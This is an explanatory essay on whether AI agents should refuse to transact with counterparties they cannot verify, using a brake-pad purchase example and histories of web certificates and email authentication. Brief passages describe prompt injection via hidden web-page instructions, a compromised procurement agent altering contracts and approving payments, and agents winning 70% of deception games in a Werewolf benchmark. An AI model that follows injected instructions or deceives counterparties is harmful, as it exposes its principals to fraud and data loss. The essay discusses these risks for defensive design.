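# Should AI agents refuse to transact with agents they cannot verify?

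## What verifying an agent means, and when refusing makes sense

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. It searches, compares, books, buys and calls on other software. Agents now deal with other agents, and the other agent in a deal, the counterparty, often belongs to a stranger. An agent can ask a counterparty for a credential, which is a signed statement that others can check, and can refuse to deal with any agent that has none. Refusing keeps out some fraud, but it also turns away honest agents whose principals never obtained the credential, and it gives power to whoever decides which credentials count. Web browsers, mail providers and app stores faced versions of this choice before AI agents did.

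In an invented example, a bicycle workshop's purchasing agent needs brake pads that cost £100 from the usual supplier. Online, it finds the sales agent of Norfield Components, a company the workshop has never heard of. The sales agent offers the same pads for £90, payable in advance. The workshop saves £10 if Norfield is honest and loses £90 if nothing arrives. The purchasing agent asks for proof, and the sales agent returns a credential that passes the check. What has the workshop learned?

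### Five things "verified" can mean

Depending on the credential, "verified" can mean that a sales agent controls a particular cryptographic key, that it acts for a known principal, that the principal authorized it to make the sale, that it runs an approved configuration, or that it has a record of good conduct. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Control of a key is the easiest thing for an agent to prove. The purchasing agent can confirm that every message came from a holder of the same key, which is authentication in the narrow sense. But anyone can generate a key in a moment, so a fraudster can pass this check with a new one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online login standards body OpenID Foundation, describes this weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a leading standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's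 open registration let clients obtain credentials "without any link to a real developer, organization, or accountable party". Several agents can also share one key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys for their agents. These are secret strings that a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

Suppose instead that the credential ties the key to a known principal, Norfield Components Ltd, a registered company with an address. The workshop now has someone to sue, but it still does not know whether Norfield delivers what it sells, or whether Norfield has authorized this agent to sell anything. The company may have set the agent up only to answer questions about stock.

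To prove delegated authority, or authorisation, an agent needs different evidence, such as a grant signed by its principal that lets it sell brake pads, up to £500 an order, until Friday. South argues that agents should carry such "on-behalf-of" grants instead of logging in as their users, so that a service can see both the person who gave permission and the agent using it. If an agent hands work to another agent, it should pass on no more permission than it has. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain check this. A valid grant can still come from a principal nobody can identify. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may do what, also warns that a compromised program can misuse a valid delegation and that a legitimate agent can act outside its scope.

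An agent can show that it has an approved configuration with an attestation, a signed report of the model, tools and instructions it is running. A swindler can run a well-tested model with sensible instructions, so an attestation is little evidence that the pads exist. Attestations also go out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, asks organisations that deploy agents to renew attestations whenever an agent or its underlying model changes. Otsuka and colleagues review a proposal to put a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. They find that, in general, current mechanisms authenticate the "container", such as a token or certificate, but do not check the "content", meaning the model's weights, its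 instructions and the intent behind its next action. An agent with valid credentials can still fall victim to prompt injection, for example by reading hidden instructions on a web page and acting on them a second later.

The remaining thing to check is the agent's record of conduct. Norfield's agent, for example, might show 400 completed orders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats reliability as a separate claim from identity and authority, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the web, where certificates authenticate domains but not conduct. Even a genuine record can mislead, because a thief who steals Norfield's key also gets its record. And where identities are easy to create, an agent can escape a bad record by switching to a new one, and one actor can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack.

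A single break-in can defeat several of these checks at once. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and detection is delayed. A supplier's agent that checked the key and the principal would have found nothing wrong with either.

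### Signatures, certificates and revocation

Most agent credentials rest on public-key signatures. The agent's operator generates a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail, and working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

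An eavesdropper could copy a signed message and send it again. Well-designed protocols prevent this by having the agent sign details specific to each request, such as the time, the address and a random number used only once. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy.

The workshop also needs to know whose public key it has. If the sales agent supplies the key and says it belongs to Norfield, the workshop has only the agent's word for it. The workshop can instead rely on a certificate, in which a third party, the certificate authority, states that the key belongs to Norfield and signs that statement with its own key. The workshop's software keeps a list of authorities it accepts. An authority on that list can sign for another authority, which signs for Norfield, and the software follows the signatures back until it reaches a key it already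 holds. The certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks before signing and its protection of its own key.

Because thieves steal keys and companies close, certificates carry an expiry date, and an authority can revoke one early. A verifier checks for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates or asking the authority about a specific one. If no answer comes, refusing blocks honest agents during every outage, while accepting lets a thief use a revoked certificate by blocking the query. Certificates that last only hours or days avoid much of this problem because a stolen one soon expires. South adds that besides cancelling a compromised agent's current credentials, its operator must delete its identity and permissions from every connected system, or someone could still use the old identity to get in.

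### The decision rule

None of these checks yields certainty, so the workshop has to act on a probability. Let G be the gain if the counterparty is honest, L the loss if it is not, and q the probability that it is honest. The expected result of dealing is qG − (1 − q)L. Refusing gives zero, because the workshop then buys from its usual supplier at the usual price. Dealing beats refusing when

q > L / (G + L).

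For the brake pads, G is 10 and L is 90, so the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. If the workshop puts the probability that Norfield is honest at 0.85, the expected result is £8.50 minus £13.50, a loss of £5, and its agent should refuse. Suppose the workshop then caps advance payments to strangers at £10, with the rest due on delivery. L falls to 10 and the threshold to 0.50. At the same probability of 0.85, the expected result is now £8.50 minus £1.50, a gain of £7, even though nobody has verified anything more about Norfield.

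Capping the advance payment works because it reduces the workshop's possible loss without reducing its gain. If the workshop instead ordered a tenth as many pads, it would risk £9 to save £1, and the threshold would still be 0.90. The cap also moves risk to Norfield, which must now ship before most of the money arrives and so has to make the same calculation about the workshop. *Provable Authority* accordingly calls for each side to verify the other.

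The rule predates AI agents. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet that is worth placing when P/(1 − P) exceeds L/G, where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. His example is a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who took a call on a Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release a ship without £200,000 in cash, and the manager arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose but had only a vague prospect of future business to gain, and based the decision on an estimate of the shipowner's trustworthiness.

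Two of Coleman's observations also apply to agents. Someone deciding whether to trust looks for information that will move the estimate well above or below the threshold, since information that leaves it on the same side does not change the decision. Coleman also distinguishes intermediaries who advise from those who guarantee. An adviser who vouches for a bad party loses credibility, whereas a guarantor loses money, as Hambros, which owed the Amsterdam bank the £200,000, would have if the shipowner had defaulted. An issuer that only signs certificates is an adviser in this sense, while one that also refunds cheated buyers acts as a guarantor and lowers L.

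The formula assumes that the decider is indifferent to risk and can estimate L. The second condition is often harder to meet. If a hostile sales agent could talk the purchasing agent into revealing customer records or bank details, the workshop would be risking much more than £90, and a cap on payments would not limit that loss.

### The credential as evidence

The credential affects q. Suppose that 95% of sales agents are honest, and that 60% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones hold it. The table below shows the numbers for 1,000 agents, and its last column gives the loss at which a deal with a gain of 10 breaks even.

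| | Honest | Dishonest | Share honest | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the credential | 570 | 10 | 98.3% | 570 |
| Does not hold it | 380 | 40 | 90.5% | 95 |
| All agents | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | 190 |

Refusing every agent without the credential stops 40 of the 50 dishonest agents (80%), but it also turns away 380 of the 950 honest ones (40%). Turning away an honest agent is called a false refusal, and dealing with a dishonest or compromised one is called a false acceptance. Here the workshop makes more than nine false refusals for every dishonest agent it stops, and it still lets in the ten dishonest agents that hold the credential.

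Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. With £90 at risk, the non-holders' 90.5% honesty rate is just above the 90% threshold. Buying once from each of the 420 would gain the workshop £3,800 from the honest ones and lose it £3,600 on the others, so refusing them all would forgo £200. If the loss were £300, the workshop should deal with holders and refuse the rest. Above £570, even holders are too risky. The credential therefore changes the decision only when the potential loss is between £95 and £570. This is consistent with the prediction in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), an economic model of automated bargaining, that traders will adopt verification first in high-value and high-frequency relationships. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes a similar approach in ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries for agents, whose design matches light checks to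 small tasks and more demanding proof to large ones.

The 60% and 20% rates assume the credential is optional, and they will change once somebody requires it. Honest agents that never bothered to get one will apply, and dishonest agents will have a new reason to get one by cheating. If the rates rise to 90% of honest agents and 60% of dishonest ones, only 82.6% of non-holders are honest. That is below the threshold, so the requirement has itself made refusing them worthwhile when it wasn't before. But the honest share of holders has also fallen, from 98.3% to 96.6%, and refusal now stops 40% of dishonest agents instead of 80%.

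Over 1,000 deals at the original stakes, accepting every agent yields £5,000 and requiring the credential yields £5,850, before subtracting the cost of the credentials. If four in five dishonest agents obtain the credential, requiring it yields £4,950, which is less than accepting everyone. The better policy therefore depends heavily on how much harder the credential is for a dishonest agent to get than for an honest one, and an issuer's published procedures may be a poor guide to that.

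### One agent's refusal and a rule for everyone

If the workshop turns Norfield away, Norfield can sell its pads to somebody else. But when a marketplace, platform or payment network decides which agents may take part at all, an honest supplier that fails the test may have nowhere else to go. Such an admission rule also creates a gatekeeper, because someone has to choose which issuers to accept. The gatekeeper may be a state. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central registration platform where others can look up an agent's developer, interfaces and compliance certificates. Anyone who believes that people have a right to send an agent in their place will object far more to a platform's ban than to one trader's refusal.

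The argument for a common rule is that traders left to themselves check too little. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for registering agents, points out that verification costs money, takes time and drives away agents unwilling to identify themselves, while a party that never checks "cannot be blamed for what they did not know". Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, never chose a counterparty and had no chance to check its credentials. The argument is strong when the harm falls on outsiders, but much weaker for brake pads, where the workshop bears its own loss and can judge for itself whether £10 is worth it.

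Refusing unverified agents by default is easy to defend inside a single organisation. TechInformed reports official advice that operators keep a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. The organisation knows which agents it has deployed, so an agent's absence from the registry is a warning sign. South finds that existing login standards work well within a single trust domain like this but have problems across several. In an open market, nobody has a complete registry, and a purchasing agent that applied the same policy would turn away nearly every new supplier, including honest ones.

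### Between yes and no

An agent that will not trust a stranger has other options, most of which reduce L, as the cap on advance payment does. Under escrow, a third party holds the workshop's £90 until the pads arrive. This reduces the loss to a fee and some delay, but both sides must trust the escrow agent and its way of settling disputes. Norfield could instead put up an £80 deposit that it forfeits if it fails to deliver. The workshop's loss would again be £10, and cheating would be less profitable, but small honest suppliers may not have £80 to spare on every order.

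Read-only access lets the purchasing agent read Norfield's catalogue but not pay or send anything confidential. This is safer but still risky, because a tool can send instructions back to the model that reads its output, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns. Human approval leaves the decision to the workshop's owner, who may have information the software lacks. But South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex, which is a reason to ask only about payments that are unusual or hard to reverse.

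*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, argues for such limits from the point of view of the business that agents visit. Some agents work through a customer's ordinary browser session, so the business may be unable to tell that it is dealing with software and therefore cannot refuse it. Spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action still protect the business. For agents that do declare themselves, Loosemore's scheme refuses any that lack a valid signature. The two parts of the scheme conflict somewhat, because an unsigned agent that expects to be refused if it declares itself has good reason to use the browser instead. The limits on the action therefore have to be sufficient without the signature check.

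### Treating every stranger as a possible adversary

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* is the fullest official treatment of the problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, which published it in August. The report sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. Where one organisation runs every agent, that organisation knows where each came from. Where several organisations sign up to shared rules, the shared framework provides assurance about its members. In open environments no one vouches for the agents, and the report advises assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems.

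Their reason is that good behaviour is poor evidence, since it accumulates only over repeated dealings and an adversary can fake it. They cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent humans. In another experiment, one persuasive adversarial agent cut a group's accuracy in debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results show that agents are bad at spotting deceivers, but not how many deceivers an agent will meet, so they can't be used to estimate q. An organisation that took q to be zero would never deal with a stranger. The advice makes better sense as a design rule that even a hostile counterparty should be able to do little damage.

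An organisation that still wants to operate in the open then has two options. The first is to limit its agent to a few tools, tight goals and fixed procedures. The paper's examples include the product-advice agent of the Australian retailer Bunnings. Customers might connect their own agents to it, but such a service has little need to know who is asking. These limits make an agent less flexible. A purchasing agent built this way, for example, might collect quotes from anyone but leave every payment to the workshop's owner.

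The other option is to keep a capable, general-purpose agent and join voluntary shared infrastructure for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance because many independent authorities run the infrastructure. The agent has to connect to it, find others that use it, and verify that they follow its standards. Reid and colleagues suggest configuring agents to decline dealings outside the trusted infrastructure, under a written policy that sets which counterparties are acceptable, at what stakes and after what checks. They add that membership does not make a counterparty trustworthy, and that agents should still assume it may be hostile.

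Much of this infrastructure does not yet exist. The technical standards are mature, but agents have no widely trusted credential issuer like Let's Encrypt, the free, automated certificate authority that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to others, so self-hosted agents have nowhere to get them. There is also no reliable way to revoke a credential, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Short expiry dates are an alternative, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

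When few honest agents have an issuer to get a credential from, lacking one is weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 95% of agents are honest, and 10% of honest agents and 2% of dishonest ones hold a credential. Then 94.6% of agents without a credential are honest, less than half a percentage point below the rate for all agents. Refusing them would turn away nine in ten honest agents.

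## Web certificates: browsers that refuse unverified sites

In 2015, 55–70% of page loads were unencrypted, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), so browsers loaded most pages without checking who was at the other end. A browser that refused unverified sites would have refused most of what people wanted to read. Google's Chrome now comes close to refusing such sites. Since October 2026, it has asked every user for permission before making an insecure connection, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced. Free certificates made this policy practical, and they became free because they prove less than the expensive ones did.

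### How a browser decides

HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, protects against anyone who controls part of the network between a reader and a site, such as the operator of a café's wifi. The browser checks that the site's certificate matches its address and has not expired. It also follows the signatures back to a root, which is the certificate of an authority on the browser's list. The site must also sign part of the opening exchange with its private key, because certificates are public and an impostor could copy one.

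Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme that admits and removes the certificate authorities their browsers trust. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), an authority must pass an audit every year, report its failures publicly and offer Chrome's users more value than risk. If the authority changes ownership, the new owner cannot assume that Chrome will still trust it. The conditions are strict because a trusted authority can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so a bank that chooses its own issuer carefully is still exposed to mistakes by all the others.

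When a check fails, Chrome shows a full-page warning in place of the site. The new warning for insecure public sites has one button to continue and another to go back. To limit annoyance, Chrome does not repeat this warning for a site the user visits regularly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. An agent working unattended has nobody to press the button, so its operator has to decide beforehand whether a failed check ends the connection.

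### Domain names and company names

Certificates differ in what the authority checks before it signs. For a domain-validated certificate, it confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. For an extended-validation certificate, it also establishes which registered company is applying, which requires the applicant to submit documents and the authority to examine them. In the brake-pad example, a domain-validated certificate would show the workshop's agent only that it had reached whoever controls a particular web address, who might be a fraudster that registered it yesterday. An extended-validation certificate would also show that this is a registered company called Norfield Components, but neither certificate would be evidence that the pads will arrive.

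### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers accepted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the attack on it. An intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators, from the security company Fox-IT, identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that their list was incomplete. One covered every subdomain of google.com.

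On 19 July, DigiNotar's staff restored a routine test that had stopped working, and it showed certificates that did not match the company's records. They revoked the ones they could find and brought in a security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem, but they had missed the Google certificate. For weeks an attacker used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the address lookups that direct browsers to websites.

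Many of the victims' browsers sent queries to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid. Investigators used these queries to count the victims and found 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. The count is rough because several people can share an address and some old browsers never sent queries. A Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a Chrome warning on a Google support forum. Chrome showed the warning because the certificate failed an additional check that Chrome made for Google's own sites. The certificate would have passed the standard check, which was the only one most sites had.

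Revocation could not fix this, because an authority can revoke only the certificates it knows about. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Some rogue certificates might have been indistinguishable from real ones. On 1 September DigiNotar therefore changed its revocation service to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. Browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

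The removal also affected honest customers, including lawyers, notaries and ministries. DigiNotar did not revoke its government certificates until 28 September, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some others beyond November, with extra precautions. A gatekeeper that drops an issuer may wrongly refuse any honest holder of that issuer's credentials.

### Logs, lifetimes and removals

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose operators can add entries but cannot delete them undetected. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects certificates that lack the timestamps it requires. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Under this system, DigiNotar's intruder could not have used the Google certificate against Chrome users without first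 publishing it where Google could see it.

The log only records a fraudulent certificate, and somebody has to check the log to find it, though Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* tells customers that the log "catches" it. A small firm that never checks gets little protection, and even an alert owner learns of the certificate only after it exists. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required authorities to log the draft before they issue the certificate, even if nobody plans to use it in a browser.

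The second repair is a shorter life. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree minimum rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum in steps, which Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

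CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives two reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, which may change as domains change hands and keys leak. Browsers can also enforce an expiry date without relying on a revocation service. By 2029, certificate authorities will be allowed to reuse a check of domain control for only 10 days, down from 398.

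Even the final limit of 47 days would have done little for the Iranian users. A certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have lasted until 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate. Short lifetimes help more with slower problems, such as someone who still holds a valid certificate for a domain they no longer own.

The browsers' heaviest sanction is to remove an issuer from their lists. In March 2017 Google accused Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. It sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and Chrome stopped accepting the old Symantec certificates in stages during 2018. In June 2024 Google accused Entrust of years of compliance failures and unkept commitments to improve, though not of a break-in.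 Chrome has rejected Entrust certificates issued since November 2024.

Google can now remove a certificate authority with less disruption than in 2011. It usually sets a cut-off date, and Chrome continues to accept the authority's earlier certificates until they expire. Chrome dates certificates by the transparency log, so an authority cannot evade the cut-off by backdating them. Customers get months to switch to another authority, and the threat of removal is more credible because carrying it out no longer breaks thousands of sites overnight.

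### Two companies called Stripe

In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll published a trick that better-behaved issuers would not have prevented. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, which was possible because American states keep separate company registers and the well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware. The certificate authority Comodo then issued the new company an extended-validation certificate. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes costs of $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, plus less than an hour of work.

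Browsers at the time displayed these certificates prominently. Willison (2017), in *Extended Validation is Broken*, noted that Apple's Safari showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, so a fraudster would not have needed a convincing domain name. The certificate would have misled almost anyone who read it, even though everything in it was true.

A Comodo employee revoked the certificate in the spring of 2018, on the ground that Carroll had chosen the name because people might confuse it with the other Stripe. The company's managers then decided that Carroll had deceived nobody, and they apologised and offered a new certificate, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018). Sectigo is Comodo CA's later name. When Hardeman (2018) protested on a Mozilla mailing list that another certificate authority had issued a certificate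 to the Kentucky company, a participant replied that the certificate fully complied with the extended-validation guidelines.

Google already doubted that showing the company name helped anyone. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) studied such indicators, partly through a field experiment far larger than any before it. According to The Register (2019), Chrome's designers concluded from this and earlier work that people did not act more cautiously, for example by withholding a password, when the name was missing. That defeats the purpose, because the name can protect visitors from a fraudulent site without the certificate only if they notice that the name is missing. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in 2019.

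The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) objected that consumers need to know who is asking for their passwords and card numbers. The objection came from an industry that sold the certificates, but the need is real. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* also concedes that no single study proved the display useless or impossible to fix.

The evidence concerns people glancing at an address bar, and software could do better. An extended-validation certificate records a company's name, registration number and place of registration. A purchasing agent that already had Stripe's registration number would have rejected the Kentucky certificate. An agent told only to "pay Stripe" would have had no more protection than a person. An agent also has no earlier number to compare when its principal has never dealt with the supplier.

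### Making the certificate free

Before 2015, price and effort were the main barriers to getting a certificate for an honest site, and they outweighed the benefit of encryption for hobbyists and small charities. The five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. Administrators often needed over an hour to install it, and they had to repeat the work each year. About a fifth of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

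Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates that require no human involvement on either side. Software on the site's server requests a certificate for a domain such as example.org. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, typically to place a particular file at a particular address on that site. It then fetches the file, which only someone in control of the site should have been able to put there, and issues the certificate. The software repeats the process before each certificate expires.

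Aas and colleagues offered only domain validation because it was the only kind they could automate completely. They also doubted that stricter kinds were worth having, since browsers treated every valid certificate for a domain alike. Let's Encrypt therefore lowered the cost of a certificate by not checking who the applicant was.

Use of encryption then rose quickly. Chrome's HTTPS share went from 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Firefox's share rose from below 30% to about 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, its director, Aas (2025), does not attribute the whole rise to Let's Encrypt. Browsers had also begun labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure", and large hosting companies had switched on certificates for all their customers. But the warning labels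 would have achieved much less if every site owner had still needed to spend $178 and an afternoon getting a certificate.

Chrome's timing matters for anyone who wants agents to refuse other agents they cannot verify. Chrome offered its strict setting as an option in 2022, when nearly all public sites could pass, and made it the default four years later. In 2015, more than half of page loads were unencrypted. The same default would have produced far more warnings then, even if Chrome had not repeated them for familiar sites, and many users would presumably have switched it off.

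Some honest parties still cannot get a certificate easily. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so a certificate authority has no single owner to verify. Thompson, Acer and colleagues exempted such private addresses from the default warning, partly because an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit them. An agent running on someone's laptop without its own domain is in a similar position to the router, except that it may deal with strangers across the internet.

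An attacker who can reroute internet traffic at the right moment can pass an automated check by answering the challenge in place of the real site. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one type of challenge also let customers of some shared hosting companies obtain certificates for domains they did not control. Let's Encrypt disabled that type of challenge at once and later replaced it.

### What the padlock says about fraud

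Fraudsters can get free certificates too. The security firm PhishLabs found that 77.6% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS in one quarter, apparently in 2020. Digital Transactions' *Phishing Gets Even Fishier* put the share at about 55% a year earlier. Fortra's *Top 10 TLDs Abused* gives 82% for a later quarter, probably in 2021, and the share may well be higher now. SecurityBrief UK describes a recent study that found encryption had become the default route for a large part of malicious activity.

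Suppose, roughly, that 95% of honest sites and 82% of phishing sites hold a certificate, and that 95% of the sites an agent might visit are honest. Then 95.7% of the sites with a certificate are honest, as are 84.1% of those without one. A valid certificate is therefore almost no evidence that a site is honest, though a missing one is a modest warning. Criminals also hijack legitimate sites, whose certificates belong to real businesses that have done nothing wrong.

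Certificates exist to stop interception and tampering on the network. They do this well even on phishing sites, where they protect a visitor's password on its way to the phisher. But *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* cites several studies in which users took browsers' security indicators as a sign that a phishing site was legitimate. An agent instructed to deal only with "verified" sites could make the same mistake.

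### The power of the browser makers

Somebody has to discipline certificate authorities, and their customers are badly placed to do it. A site owner pays the authority, but the site's visitors suffer if the authority is careless, and choosing a careful authority does not stop a careless one from issuing a false certificate for the same domain. Browser makers can punish careless authorities, and they supervise them closely. In August 2026 Google told the Japanese authority SECOM (2026) that SECOM had extended Chrome's trust to another organisation's issuing certificates without permission. If the other organisation is insecure, that kind of extension could lead to a failure like DigiNotar's.

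Other rules have less to do with stopping impostors. The same month, aaron (2026) of Let's Encrypt filed a public incident report because the certificate authority's policy document lacked a sentence promising to follow Google's policy.

Formally, browser makers share power with certificate issuers. A ballot of the CA/Browser Forum needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and half plus one of the browser makers'. The vote on shorter certificate lifetimes passed 25 to 0 among issuers, with five abstentions (including Entrust), and 4 to 0 among Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. When four browser makers vote, any two can block a proposal. Each can also impose stricter rules without a vote, since websites have little use for certificates that Chrome, for example, rejects. Google, which reserves decisions about its list of trusted issuers to its "sole discretion", also runs a certificate authority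 and so regulates its own competitors.

Google consults certificate authorities, and it changed a draft of its 2025 policy after 19 of them sent 98 comments, according to Google's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025). But it can also move fast. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys of a common type, called P-256, on 15 March 2027, as part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that depend on such a key have 102 days to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. The change may be wise, and a committee would probably have taken longer, but site owners must meet a deadline that one company set without giving them a say.

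An organisation can avoid these rules by running a private certificate authority, whose certificates work on any machine the organisation has configured to accept them. This limits the browser makers' power, but it helps little with strangers, whose machines will not be configured to accept those certificates.

### When both sides are software

The needs of browsers and other software have diverged on client authentication. In an encrypted connection, the client opens the connection and the server answers. Usually only the server presents a certificate, because a person using a browser logs in by other means. When two programs connect, both can present certificates, which is called mutual authentication. Every certificate lists its permitted uses, and public authorities used to list both the client and server roles.

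Under Google's policy, Chrome will accept an issuer only if the public certificates it issues on or after 15 March 2027 list the server role alone. Google wants each root certificate in Chrome's list to serve a single purpose, and Chrome uses the list only to check servers. Let's Encrypt removed the client role from its standard certificates in February 2026 and let the last users of a temporary alternative continue until 8 July. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) attributes the change to Google's requirements and suggests that many users would do better with a private certificate authority.

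This affected chat servers first. XMPP is an open messaging network in which independently run servers connect to one another, much as mail servers do, and whichever server opens the connection acts as the client. Monal's *Upgrade ejabberd on Debian* warned operators that connections would fail because a server with a server-only certificate could no longer prove its name when it opened a connection. Agents from different organisations have the same problem. If the workshop's agent contacts Norfield's, Norfield's agent can prove its domain with a free certificate. The workshop's agent can't do the same, even if the workshop owns a domain, because standard software on Norfield's side will reject a certificate without the client role.

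The XMPP developers found two ways around this. Prosody's *Upcoming changes to Let's Encrypt and how they affect operators* explains that Prosody's server software accepts a server-only certificate from either side, reasoning that the certificate proves control of the domain whichever side opened the connection. An attempt to add this practice to internet standards failed to win consensus, so it works only where the receiving software allows it. Many servers also fall back on an older method that checks the connecting server's claimed name through the domain name system. The Prosody team complains that browser makers are increasingly hostile to other software using these certificates.

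Agents could copy either method. A group of companies could also set up its own authority and agree to accept it, and DigiCert (2025) pointed out that software which does not need Chrome's trust can avoid the rule. A private authority suits banks or regular trading partners better than a workshop buying from a supplier it found that morning. For strangers, a more promising approach is for each organisation to sign its messages with a key published on its own website, as signed agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol partly do. The site's ordinary server certificate protects the published key from tampering, and neither agent needs a client certificate. Each agent would learn which domain it was dealing with, but would still have to decide whether to trust the domain's owner with £90.

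## Email authentication: from open delivery to refusing unsigned mail

Email already lets one organisation check another's signature without a certificate authority. A company publishes its public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of domain names, and a receiving mail server looks it up when a message arrives. For most of email's history these checks were optional, and mail providers delivered messages whatever sender's address they carried. Providers took nearly two decades to go from the first checks to refusing mail from large senders that fail them.

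### One message from Norfield

Suppose Norfield Components emails the workshop an invoice from accounts@norfield.example. The message carries two sender addresses. The workshop reads the one in the From line. Mail servers return undeliverable messages to the other, called the envelope address, which most readers never see. Email's original design let a sender write anything in either.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) covers the envelope address. Norfield publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the workshop's mail provider checks that the message came from one of them. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature. Norfield's server signs the body and some of the headers, naming norfield.example as the signing domain, and the provider fetches the public key from that domain's records to verify the signature.

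A fraudster who owns a domain can pass SPF and DKIM for that domain and still write Norfield's address in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring alignment, where at least one domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From line. In relaxed alignment, mail.norfield.example matches norfield.example because both belong to the same organisation, while strict alignment requires identical names. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, reports that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

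The table shows the usual results for four messages that all have Norfield's address in the From line.

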